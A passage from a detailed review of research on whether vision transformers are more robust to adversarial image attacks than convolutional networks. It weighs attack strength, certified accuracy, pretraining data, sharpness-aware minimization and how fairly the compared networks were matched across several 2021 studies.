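In further tests with other training methods at the same radius, AAS lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD by at most 5.5 points. Even 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD did not close the gap, which illustrates why a plateau does not prove that an attack has found the best change. Ordinary 20-step PGD also did not bring the adversarially trained ViT's accuracy to zero even at a radius of 100 levels, which is a classic warning sign of a failing attack. PGD with AAS did so at about 60. The ViTs that Shao and colleagues tested showed nothing so extreme.

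Jain and Dutta measure robust accuracy on the rescaled network rather than the original, which may overstate the strength of AAS. On CIFAR-10, rescaling lowers clean accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.3%, but it may also make the network somewhat easier to fool. A better test would compute the altered pictures on the rescaled network and then try them on the original.

Underflow may also be less important than the paper suggests. In the example with a gap of 20, the computer can represent the small weight, and the derivative is about two billionths. That is the true derivative, so more precise arithmetic would hardly help the attacker. The attacker's problem is mostly that softmax is nearly flat when one score is much larger than the others. The effect on PGD is much the same as that of underflow, because the gradient does little to steer it toward changing the attention weights.

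### Could softmax explain the lead of 2021?

The lead that remained at the smallest radius was almost certainly not a failure of the attacks. The largest improvement over 100-step PGD in Jain and Dutta's tables was 7.6 points, at a radius of sixteen levels, while ViT-S/16 led ResNet50-32x4d by 35 points under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001. AutoAttack was also stronger than PGD with AAS in every comparison Jain and Dutta published, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. Their correction finds many of the adversarial changes that PGD misses, but that is no reason to think AutoAttack misses them too.

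The effect is also smaller at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10, Jain and Dutta found that the improvement fell from 7.6 points at sixteen levels to 3.1 at eight and 2.4 at four. Shao's comparison of PGD with AutoAttack went no higher than 2.6 levels. Softmax in the attention layers also cannot be the main reason PGD overstated robustness in Shao's experiments. ConvNeXt-S is a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows design choices from transformers but has no self-attention. At ε = 0.001, it fell from 42.4% under PGD to 15.9% under AutoAttack, a much larger drop than that of ViT-S/16.

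The answer is less certain at ε = 0.003, where the lead under AutoAttack was only about 6 points. An attack that gained a few more points on the ViT could remove most of that lead. Jain and Dutta's main results don't settle this, because they come from adversarially trained networks and radii of four levels or more. They did test a ViT-B/16 with standard training, but against patch attacks, where AAS lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points in one case and 4.5 in another. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers*, a 2026 CVPR paper, says that research on the adversarial robustness of ViTs is limited and that most studies are still biased towards convolutional networks.

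### A comparison that needs no attack

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy, but a certificate gives a lower limit. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size will alter the classifier's answer, whatever the attack. Shao and colleagues computed certificates by denoised randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier around an existing network. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture, passes each copy through a denoiser (a second network trained to remove noise), classifies the results with the existing network and returns the most frequent answer.

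The guarantee depends on how clearly the winning answer wins. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most frequent answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any alteration with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Shao and colleagues used σ = 0.25, heavy noise of about 64 grey levels. If the winner gets 90% of the answers and the runner-up 10%, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. A radius of 0.5 requires the winner to get about 97.7%. Because the procedure estimates these probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

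Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guarantee of at least the given radius.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 59.4% | 44.2% | 39.7% | 20.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 63.5% | 49.5% | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| ResNet50 | 45.8% | 31.4% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 51.6% | 39.2% | 34.8% | 18.8% |

Both transformers lead at every radius in the table, and failed attacks cannot explain this. Their lead is much smaller over ConvNeXt-S than over ResNet50. At a radius of 0.5, ViT-S/16 leads ConvNeXt-S by only 5 points.

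The attacks limit the change to each value in a picture, while the certificates limit the ℓ2 norm of the whole change. If each of the 150,528 values changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 norm is at most ε√150,528, or about 388ε. For ε = 0.001 this is 0.388, so the certificates at 0.4 cover every attack that Shao and colleagues allowed at their smallest radius, provided that both limits apply to the same pixel scale. For ε = 0.003 it is 1.16, and no network in the experiment had any certified accuracy even at 0.9, so the certificates provide no evidence about the lead under AutoAttack at the radius where it is in most doubt.

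They also apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the plain network that the attacks targeted. Denoisers raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 5.0% to 64.8% for ViT-S/16 and from 6.0% to 47.8% for the ResNets, so the result depends heavily on the denoiser, which is itself a convolutional network. Shao and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each classifier so that the classifier would give the same answer as on the original picture. They found this harder for the ResNet than for ViT-S/16.

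That 17-point difference exists without any attack, and it is larger than the 13-point difference in certified accuracy at radius 0.5. ViT-S/16 was certified at radius 0.5 on about 61% of the noisy pictures it classified correctly, compared with about 56% for ResNet50. Most of the certified lead over ResNet50 therefore comes from how well each network classifies denoised pictures, and a better denoiser for the ResNet might remove much of it.

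## What pretraining data and training method contributed

The plain ViTs that remained more robust than CNNs under AutoAttack had been trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, while most of those CNNs had been trained only on the 1.3 million of ImageNet. Of the three papers from 2021, the one by Bhojanapalli and colleagues could best separate the effect of data from that of architecture, because it compared the same networks after pretraining on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M and fine-tuning for ImageNet. The researchers used saved networks, with ViTs from Dosovitskiy's group and BiT-style ResNets from Kolesnikov's, so they could not hold the rest of the training recipe fixed.

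### One grey level, three datasets

Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet validation images with FGSM and PGD, both limited to one grey level. They converted this limit to each network's pixel scale, so normalisation did not give any network an easier test.

Their PGD took eight steps of an eighth of a level each, just enough to reach the one-level limit. A pixel that starts at 120 reaches 121 if its gradient keeps the same sign for all eight steps, but ends at 120.75 if the sign reverses for one step. With more steps, an attacker could correct an early mistake and still reach the limit. The attack was weak, and possibly weaker against transformers, since ViT-B/16 lost more accuracy than any other network when Huang and colleagues added steps.

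In the ResNet names, the number after the "x" is the layer width relative to an ordinary ResNet. The pairs come from the paper's appendix.

| Pretraining data | ViT | ResNet | FGSM: ViT | FGSM: ResNet | PGD: ViT | PGD: ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | B/16 | 101x1 | 30.6% | 14.7% | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | B/32 | 50x3 | 31.5% | 22.1% | 17.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | L/16 | 101x3 | 27.8% | 23.6% | 13.0% | 7.3% |
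| ImageNet | L/32 | 152x4 | 26.3% | 33.3% | 16.0% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | B/16 | 101x1 | 31.3% | 33.5% | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | B/32 | 50x3 | 36.7% | 42.2% | 15.9% | 13.0% |
| ImageNet-21k | L/16 | 101x3 | 40.5% | 44.4% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| ImageNet-21k | L/32 | 152x4 | 41.6% | 47.2% | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| JFT-300M | B/16 | 101x1 | 22.9% | 30.6% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| JFT-300M | B/32 | 50x3 | 25.7% | 40.0% | 9.5% | 13.4% |
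| JFT-300M | L/16 | 101x3 | 43.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| JFT-300M | L/32 | 152x4 | 40.9% | 52.7% | 17.6% | 17.9% |

With 1,000 pictures, a gap of less than about three points under PGD, or four under FGSM, could be chance.

The transformers did best, relative to the ResNets, when both had trained on ImageNet alone. They led in all four pairs under PGD and in three of the four under FGSM. The pairs are poorly matched in size. ViT-B/16 has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-101x1, and ViT-L/32 has about a third as many as ResNet-152x4. But the mismatch can't explain the lead under PGD, because the worst ViT in that group (13.0%) still beat the best ResNet (10.5%).

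After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the ResNets led in every pair under FGSM. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report the opposite for PGD, but that result depends mostly on one pair, in which ViT-L/32 beat ResNet-152x4 by 10.8 points. The other three gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

After pretraining on JFT-300M, a network's size mattered more than its type. Under FGSM, larger networks generally did better. Under PGD, accuracy rose with size up to about 300 million parameters and then levelled off. ViT-L/16, with 307 million, kept 19.7% accuracy, and a ResNet three times as large kept 17.9%. The transformers no longer had a lead, as the two base-size ViTs were slightly behind their ResNet counterparts and the two large ones were level with theirs.

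### Pretraining helped the ResNets more

The paper says that pretraining on larger datasets improves robustness to adversarial attacks. This is true of the ResNets. Under PGD, all four did better with either of the larger datasets than with ImageNet alone, and ResNet-101x1's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 10.5% with ImageNet-21k.

Larger pretraining datasets did not consistently make the ViTs more robust. ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack fell from 14.3% with ImageNet to 10.3% with ImageNet-21k and 5.4% with JFT-300M, while its clean accuracy rose from 77.8% to 85.6%. ViT-B/32 also got worse with each larger dataset. ViT-L/16 improved each time, and ViT-L/32 improved with ImageNet-21k but got worse with JFT-300M. The base-size networks may have lacked the capacity to turn the extra data into robustness, but the experiment did not test this.

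The paper's condition that ViTs need enough pretraining data therefore fits the PGD results poorly. The ViTs' clearest lead over the ResNets came with the smallest dataset, and more data removed it, largely because the ResNets improved. In their closing list of findings, Bhojanapalli and colleagues describe the two kinds of network as equally vulnerable to PGD. That is a fair summary of the JFT-300M results and most of the ImageNet-21k results, but not of the results for ImageNet alone.

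Vision transformers' lead after training on ImageNet alone is some evidence that architecture affects robustness, since the convolutional networks were trained on the same images. But the researchers used a short attack and did not match the training recipes.

### Why FGSM favoured the ResNets

Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the ResNets looked more robust than the ViTs under FGSM because of the ViT's first layer. That layer applies a single matrix to all 768 values of a 16×16 patch, so the gradient at the original image is already coordinated across the whole patch. A ResNet processes the image through small overlapping filters, and its gradient is less coordinated over large areas. One step along the gradient would therefore do more damage to a ViT. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can build up a coordinated pattern against a ResNet too.

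The changes PGD made to the images are consistent with this explanation, since they line up with the patch borders for ViTs and look more irregular for ResNets. The researchers did not test the explanation directly, but their results allow a rough check. If it is right, FGSM should come closer to PGD on networks with larger patches. In all six comparisons of ViTs of the same size, the gap between the two attacks was smaller with 32×32 patches than with 16×16 patches. For ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k, it was 16.9 points with the larger patches and 24.3 with the smaller ones. Three of the six differences were about one point or less, so this is weak support.

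As with Mahmood's large BiT, a high FGSM score does not mean these ResNets are harder to fool. ResNet-152x4, pretrained on JFT-300M, kept 52.7% accuracy under FGSM but only 17.9% under PGD at the same radius.

### Corrupted pictures gave the opposite trend

On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, the transformers improved relative to the ResNets as the pretraining data grew. ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 are the pair closest in size, with 307 and 401 million parameters.

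| Pretraining data | Corrupted pictures: ViT-L/16 | Corrupted pictures: ResNet-101x3 | PGD: ViT-L/16 | PGD: ResNet-101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 49.3% | 53.4% | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | 70.0% | 63.1% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| JFT-300M | 76.1% | 69.2% | 19.7% | 19.5% |

On corrupted pictures, the transformer went from four points behind to seven ahead. Under attack, it went from nearly six points ahead to level.

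Bhojanapalli and colleagues attribute the transformers' poor results with little data to their lack of convolution's built-in assumptions. They also found that accuracy on clean images largely predicts accuracy on corrupted ones, but it does not predict accuracy under attack. Of the eight networks in the attack table trained only on ImageNet, ViT-L/32 had the lowest clean accuracy, 71.5%, and the second-highest accuracy under PGD.

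The ViTs' deficit on corrupted images was also less general than the paper's text suggests. Trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-B/16 scored 52.2%, slightly above ResNet-101x1 (50.2%) and the much larger ResNet-50x3 (51.1%). Only the large ViTs did clearly worse than ResNets of similar size.

### Two CNNs trained on web photographs

Shao and colleagues claimed that pretraining does not explain the ViTs' lead. Their main evidence was two CNNs pretrained on datasets larger than ImageNet-21k. ResNet50-swsl was pretrained on IG-1B-Targeted, which has 940 million images, and ResNeXt-32x4d-ssl on YFCC100M, which has 100 million. Both were then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

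| Network | Pictures in pretraining | PGD, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-swsl | 940 million | 24.7% | 8.1% |
| ResNeXt-32x4d-ssl | 100 million | 23.0% | 6.5% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | none | 28.2% | 13.2% |
| ResNet18 | none | 24.9% | 14.3% |

The web-pretrained networks did no better than the other two under PGD and somewhat worse under AutoAttack. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the data explanation, in which any network trained on enough images becomes more robust. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining in general, because it comes from only two networks.

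The kind of pretraining is one of several possible reasons for the disagreement with Bhojanapalli and colleagues. The BiT networks learned from labelled images through standard supervised training, while the two web-pretrained CNNs used what Shao and colleagues call semi-weakly supervised methods, designed for huge collections without carefully checked labels. The two methods may teach a network to rely on different features.

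The attacks also differ. An eight-point gain under eight-step PGD might shrink or disappear under AutoAttack, which neither study ran on the BiT networks. For example, ResNet50-swsl, a web-pretrained CNN, matched ResNet18 under PGD but was six points behind it under AutoAttack.

The third difference is in what each paper compared. Bhojanapalli and colleagues could compare the same architecture across three datasets. Shao and colleagues tested CNNs to find out whether pretraining explained the lead of ViTs over CNNs, which works only if pretraining affects both families alike. But in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' PGD results, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the accuracy of ResNet-101x1 by 8.5 points and lowered that of ViT-B/16 by 4.

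Neither paper found any sign that pretraining gave ViT-B/16 its robustness, but their results for CNNs conflict. If the BiT results hold up under stronger attacks, an ordinary ResNet is too weak a baseline for a pretrained ViT.

### The same architecture trained three ways

The most informative comparison in Shao and colleagues' paper is between three networks that share the ViT-B/16 architecture but were trained differently. DeiT-B/16 was trained on ImageNet alone with heavy augmentation. The ordinary ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ViT-SAM-B/16 was trained on ImageNet alone with only basic augmentation, using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

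| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.001 | PGD, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B/16 | 81.3% | 46.6% | 14.3% | 20.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 75.7% | 48.9% | 14.6% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | 76.7% | 63.4% | 37.0% | 59.8% | 26.0% | 8.4% |

At ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, the best of the three networks kept almost three times the accuracy of the worst. Part of this difference did not appear under PGD, where DeiT-B/16 and the pretrained ViT-B/16 were within about two points of each other at both radii. Under AutoAttack, they were 19 points apart at the smaller radius. The training method can therefore change how much a weak attack overstates a network's robustness, even when the architecture stays the same.

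The figures for the pretrained ViT-B/16 may be slightly too high. The first version of the paper gave attack success rates, which reach 100% even for networks that misclassify a quarter of the unaltered pictures, so they must count only pictures that the network had classified correctly. If the 39.8% is a share of those pictures and the other two figures are shares of all pictures, the comparable score is about 30%, which doesn't change the order of the three networks.

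Clean accuracy does not explain the models' order by robust accuracy. DeiT-B/16 fits a trade-off between the two, with the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy, but ViT-SAM-B/16 has higher clean and robust accuracy than the pretrained ViT-B/16.

Distillation also made a large difference. The DeiT-B/16 that learned from a teacher network kept 42.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, compared with 20.4% for the version trained without distillation. Accuracy rose from 30.2% to 43.1% for the small DeiT and from 23.4% to 31.1% for the tiny one. The teacher was a CNN, so these gains seem to conflict with the theory that transformers are robust because they avoid the features that CNNs learn.

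### What sharpness-aware minimization does

Ordinary training looks for weights w that give a low loss L(w) on the training pictures. Two sets of weights can have the same loss and still differ in what happens nearby. At a sharp minimum, a small change in the weights makes the loss shoot up. At a flat minimum, the loss hardly changes. SAM, which Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

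minimise over w: max L(w + v) subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ

Here v is a change to the weights and ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. Finding the worst v exactly would take too long, so SAM estimates it with one step along the gradient:

v = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖₂

SAM then computes the gradient again at w + v and uses that gradient to update the original weights w. Each update therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one. The first step resembles FGSM, except that it changes the weights instead of the pictures. SAM never shows the network an attacked picture, so it is a form of standard training.

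Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) found in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* that ordinary training leaves ViTs at very sharp minima, as measured by the largest curvature of the loss. They therefore applied sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to ViTs.

| Network, trained on ImageNet alone | Largest curvature | Clean accuracy | Corrupted pictures |
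|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-152 with SAM | 42.0 | 79.3% | 52.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 | 74.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | 20.9 | 79.9% | 56.5% |

With the same data and basic augmentation, SAM helped the transformer far more than the ResNet. The ResNet did better on both ordinary and corrupted images with the standard optimiser, but the transformer did better on both with SAM. The choice of optimiser therefore determined which model appeared more robust to corruption.

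*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuitive argument for why a network that tolerates changes to its weights should also tolerate changes to its input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the output from Wx to Wx + Wδ, while SAM changes it to Wx + Vx by adding V to the weights. Later layers receive a slightly shifted signal in both cases, so training them to tolerate one kind of shift may help with the other. The match is loose because SAM uses a single weight change for a whole batch of images, while an attacker designs a separate δ for each image.

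They also prove a result for a very simple linear classifier. It sees one input that agrees with the label with probability p and that small changes cannot reverse. It also sees n weak inputs, each with an average signal of size η, which an attacker can reverse. The classifier is more robust if it relies more on the first input. Let W_R be the weight on that input divided by the sum of the other weights. Standard training gives

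W_R = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2nη)

Adversarial training with a radius ε smaller than η multiplies W_R by η/(η − ε), so it doubles W_R when ε is half of η. SAM multiplies W_R by about 1 + ⅔ρ², an increase of less than 1% when ρ is 0.1. The proof correctly predicts the direction of SAM's effect, but the predicted effect is small, and a linear classifier is very different from a ViT.

The measured effect can be much larger. In the opening example of Zhang and colleagues, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% and clean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%. The attack limited the ℓ2 norm of the change to 32/255. Adversarial training under the same kind of limit reached 57.5% accuracy under attack but only 64.2% clean accuracy. The researchers report that SAM gave better robustness than standard methods across several architectures, so there is no reason to think only transformers benefit.

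Flatness cannot fully explain the three ViT-B/16 results. Chen and colleagues point out that strong augmentation also smooths the loss, but DeiT-B/16, which had the heaviest augmentation of the three, was the easiest to fool.

### How much of the difference is due to SAM

ViT-SAM-B/16 differs from the pretrained ViT-B/16 in two ways, since it was trained with SAM and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The right control would be a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch on ImageNet without SAM, which Shao and colleagues did not test.

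Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, which kept 14.3% accuracy under PGD at a radius of one grey level (about 0.004). Shao and colleagues tested ViT-SAM-B/16 under PGD at radii on either side of that, and it kept 37.0% at 0.003 and 20.1% at 0.005. The 20.1% is still higher than 14.3%, despite the larger radius and five times as many attack steps. SAM therefore probably explains most of the gain, and skipping the larger dataset only a small part. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different image sizes and training recipes.

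### What the spread means for "inherent"

Changing how the transformer was trained had a bigger effect on robustness than replacing the ResNet with a transformer. At ε = 0.001, the pretrained ViT-B/16 led ResNet50-32x4d by about 27 points under AutoAttack, while the three ViT-B/16 networks differed from one another by as much as 39 points. At ε = 0.003, the pretrained ViT-B/16 led the ResNet by about 5 points, and ViT-SAM-B/16 led the pretrained version by more than 20.

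Training a vision transformer with the DeiT method nearly removes its lead over convolutional networks. DeiT-B/16 keeps 20.4% accuracy under attack, only seven points more than ResNet50-32x4d and about the same as the 21.6% for SEResNet50, a ResNet that also reweights its channels. At ε = 0.003, all three keep less than 1%.

These results rule out the strong reading of "inherently more robust", that being a ViT is enough to give a network a certain level of resistance to attack. They don't rule out a weaker reading, that self-attention might still give an advantage over convolution under any given training recipe, even if the recipe matters more. The SAM results cannot settle this, because Shao and colleagues compared a SAM-trained transformer with ordinarily trained CNNs, although SAM-trained ResNets existed.

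## Which networks were compared, and what matched training changed

The size of the transformers' reported lead also depends on which networks a paper compares. Shao and colleagues tested more than 20 classifiers, using public weights that different developers had trained in different ways. The first version of their paper compared ViT-S/16 with VGG16, a CNN design from 2014. The later version kept the VGG16 result but replaced ViT-S/16 with ViT-SAM-B/16, the transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

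### The networks behind the headline

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level.

| Network | Parameters | Pretraining pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | 87 million | none | 59.8% |
| ViT-S/16 | 49 million | 14 million | 48.1% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 22 million | none | 30.2% |
| SEResNet50 | 28 million | none | 21.6% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | none | 16.7% |
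| ResNet50-32x4d | 25 million | none | 13.2% |
| Swin-S/4 | 50 million | none | 7.9% |
| ShuffleNet | 2 million | none | 6.1% |

Both versions give 16.7% as the best result for a CNN, but SEResNet50 scored 21.6%. Shao and colleagues describe its reweighting of channels as a form of attention, which may be why they left it out. But the network has no self-attention between patches, and they list it among their CNN baselines. Including it cuts ViT-S/16's lead from 31.4 points to 26.5.

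The choice of transformer mattered more. Replacing ViT-S/16 with ViT-SAM-B/16 raised the lead over VGG16 from 31.4 to 43.1 points. The text of the paper also compares ViT-S/16 with ShuffleNet, a network designed for mobile phones with about one twenty-fifth as many parameters.

The fairest pair in the table is DeiT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d, which are close in size and had no pretraining. The transformer leads ResNet50-32x4d by 17 points and SEResNet50 by 8.6. But DeiT-S/16 was trained with much heavier augmentation than an ordinary ResNet, so this pair doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either.

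Swin is a transformer that computes self-attention only within small image windows and shifts the windows between layers. All four Swin networks in the study were easier to fool than several CNNs, including ResNet18. ResNet18 kept 14.3%, while the two largest Swin networks kept less than 5%. Shao and colleagues class Swin as a hybrid and attribute its weakness to the windows. That may be right, but it limits the robustness claim to plain ViTs, in which every patch can attend to every other.

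They also argue that a larger share of transformer blocks makes a hybrid more robust, because T2T-ViT's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.8% with ten more blocks. But the larger T2T-ViT is also wider, with vectors of 512 numbers instead of 384, and has almost three times as many parameters, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

### A patch network without attention

Other groups soon reported a similar lead for ViTs. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) ran 20 steps of PGD on pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Besides ViTs and ResNets, they tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts pictures into patches like a ViT but combines them with small fully connected networks instead of self-attention. Their attack success rates count every wrong answer, including mistakes on unaltered pictures,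 so subtracting them from 100% gives robust accuracy.

| Network and training data | Clean accuracy | 0.1 level | 0.3 level | 0.5 level | 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 90.7% | 77.4% | 36.4% | 13.5% | 2.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 70.8% | 31.7% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Mixer-B/16, ImageNet | 86.2% | 70.5% | 36.6% | 18.0% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 93.0% | 64.2% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
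| ResNet-50, web photographs | 96.3% | 60.6% | 9.8% | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The pretrained ViT-B/16 leads the ordinary ResNet-50 by almost 23 points at 0.3 of a level, which is close to Shao's smallest radius, but by only two points at one level. The ViT trained on ImageNet alone does nearly as well as the pretrained one, which again suggests that ViT-B/16's robustness did not come from the larger dataset.

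Under PGD, MLP-Mixer does about as well as the ViTs without any self-attention. If that result is reliable, their lead over convolutional networks may come from something the two designs share, such as cutting the picture into patches. But Benz and colleagues also found that the Mixer was no better than ResNet-50 under the C&W attack. The average successful change had an ℓ2 norm of 0.375 for the Mixer, 0.371 for ResNet-50 and 0.468 for the pretrained ViT-B/16. Shao and colleagues likewise found ViTs more robust than MLP-Mixer, so the tie under PGD may partly reflect a weak attack.

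Under the C&W attack, fooling ViT-B/16 took a change about 26% larger on average than fooling ResNet-50. An attack that uses only the network's predictions made the difference look much bigger, with norms of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. But the changes it found for ViT-B/16 were over eight times as large as those C&W found, so it had stopped far from the smallest change that would fool the network.

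Benz and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, but warn that with public models it is nearly impossible to rule out every factor besides architecture. The ViT-B/16 they tested had more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet-50.

### A ranking that changed with the attack

A broader test gave a less consistent result. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) compared three plain ViTs, four hybrids and three CNNs. For most attacks, they used 1,000 ImageNet images that all ten networks had classified correctly. This removes differences in clean accuracy but favours images that are easy to classify.

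Their abstract states that plain or hybrid ViTs are more robust than CNNs, but the detailed results are mixed:

- Under ten-step PGD at one grey level, ViT-S/16 was the most robust. The ResNets were about level with ViT-L/16 and did better than ViT-B/16.
- Under FGSM at one level, the hybrids did best. ViT-L/16 beat the ResNets, but ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 did not.
- Under a version of C&W that limits the largest pixel change, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 did best.
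- AutoAttack, averaged over radii of one, two and four levels, again favoured ViT-S/16.

The abstract's claim holds in that a transformer came first in each of these tests, but it was not always the same one, and an average transformer did not reliably beat a ResNet. At a perturbation size of four levels, PGD left ResNet-50 with 1.3% accuracy, ViT-B/16 with 0.5% and ViT-S/16 with 0.1%, which put the ResNet ahead by only about ten images.

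An attack that changes only a few pixels fooled every network on all 100 pictures tested, so Aldahdooh and colleagues instead compared how badly it had damaged each picture. They concluded that plain ViTs were more robust. But the attack had to change more pixels to fool the CNNs, which by the researchers' own reasoning counts in the CNNs' favour.

The convolutional baselines also ranked differently across studies. VGG16 was the strongest ordinary CNN in Shao's AutoAttack test at a quarter of a level, but the weakest of all ten networks under Aldahdooh and colleagues' PGD at one level. Comparing a transformer with VGG16 can therefore make the transformer's lead look unusually small or large, depending on the test.

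### Why ViT-B/16 has several clean accuracies

Published figures disagree even about how well the same ViTs classify unaltered ImageNet pictures.

| Source of the figure | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 77.6% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | not tested | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Benz and colleagues | not tested | 81.4% | 82.9% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | 77.9% | 81.8% | 83.1% |

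Shao and colleagues and Aldahdooh and colleagues both cite timm, a public library of image models, as a source of weights. Their figures for ViT-S/16 are almost the same, but Shao's are about six points lower for ViT-B/16 and four points lower for ViT-L/16. Different versions of the weights or different image preparation may explain these gaps, but there is no direct evidence for either.

The cause matters because some errors would also distort the attack results. If a network were trained on pixel values divided by 0.5 but tested on values divided by 0.225, it would make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and each change by the attacker would be 2.2 times as large as intended when it reached the network. The test would then make the network look less robust than it is. An outdated set of weights could distort the result in either direction.

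The discrepancy makes Shao's exact figures for the pretrained ViT-B/16 less reliable, including its 19-point lead over DeiT-B/16 under AutoAttack. It does not undermine the first version's headline result, which used ViT-S/16. It also cannot be the only reason ViT-S/16 was more robust than the larger ViT-B/16, since Aldahdooh and colleagues found the same order under PGD with a ViT-B/16 whose clean accuracy was 81.8%.

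### A better-matched pair, tested mostly without an attacker

In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), Paul and Chen ask whether ViTs might be "inherently more robust" and answer yes. Their main comparison is better matched than Shao's. It is between ViT-L/16, with 305 million parameters, and BiT-M-R101x3, with 388 million. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and their clean accuracies are within half a point of each other. Their training still differed in some ways, such as the optimiser.

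Most of the evidence, however, comes from six image datasets that involve no attacker. ViT-L/16 correctly classified 28.1% of the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, 4.3 times the BiT's share. On corrupted images, its error score was 45.5, compared with 58.3 for the BiT. But in a test of whether changing the background could mislead a network, an ordinary ResNet-50 did best of the three, scoring 22.3% to ViT-L/16's 20.0% and the BiT's 3.8%.

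Paul and Chen's only PGD experiment was much smaller, using 100 images. They plotted how quickly the loss rose but did not report robust accuracy. The attack radius was 0.002 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or 0.001 on the usual 0 to 1 scale. ViT-L/16's loss rose more slowly than the BiT model's, but as with Shao's loss curves, a lower loss does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found no clear difference between a similar pair under PGD at one grey level. The large lead on difficult photographs is therefore weak evidence about robustness to attacks. Paul and Chen's paper is also not fully independent support for Shao's claim, because Pin-Yu Chen co-wrote both papers.

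### The charge of unfair comparison

In November 2021, Bai, Mei and colleagues argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier studies had not justified their conclusions, because they had compared networks of different sizes and, in Shao's case, networks trained in different ways. They instead chose DeiT-S and ResNet-50, and trained both for 100 passes through ImageNet. The table compares their pair with the earlier ones.

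| Paper | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, first version | ViT-S/16: 49 million parameters, ImageNet-21k, 77.6% clean | VGG16: 138 million, ImageNet, 71.6% clean |
| Shao and colleagues, later version | ViT-SAM-B/16: 87 million, ImageNet, 76.7% | VGG16, as above |
| Benz and colleagues | ViT-B/16: 87 million, ImageNet-21k, 81.4% | ResNet-50: 25 million, ImageNet, 76.1% |
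| Aldahdooh and colleagues | ViT-B/16: 87 million, ImageNet-21k, 81.8% | ResNet-50: 25 million, ImageNet, 79.0% |
| Paul and Chen | ViT-L/16: 305 million, ImageNet-21k, 85.2% | BiT-M-R101x3: 388 million, ImageNet-21k, 84.7% |
| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S: 22 million, ImageNet, 76.8% | ResNet-50: 25 million, ImageNet, 76.9% |

The clean accuracy for VGG16 is Aldahdooh and colleagues' measurement.

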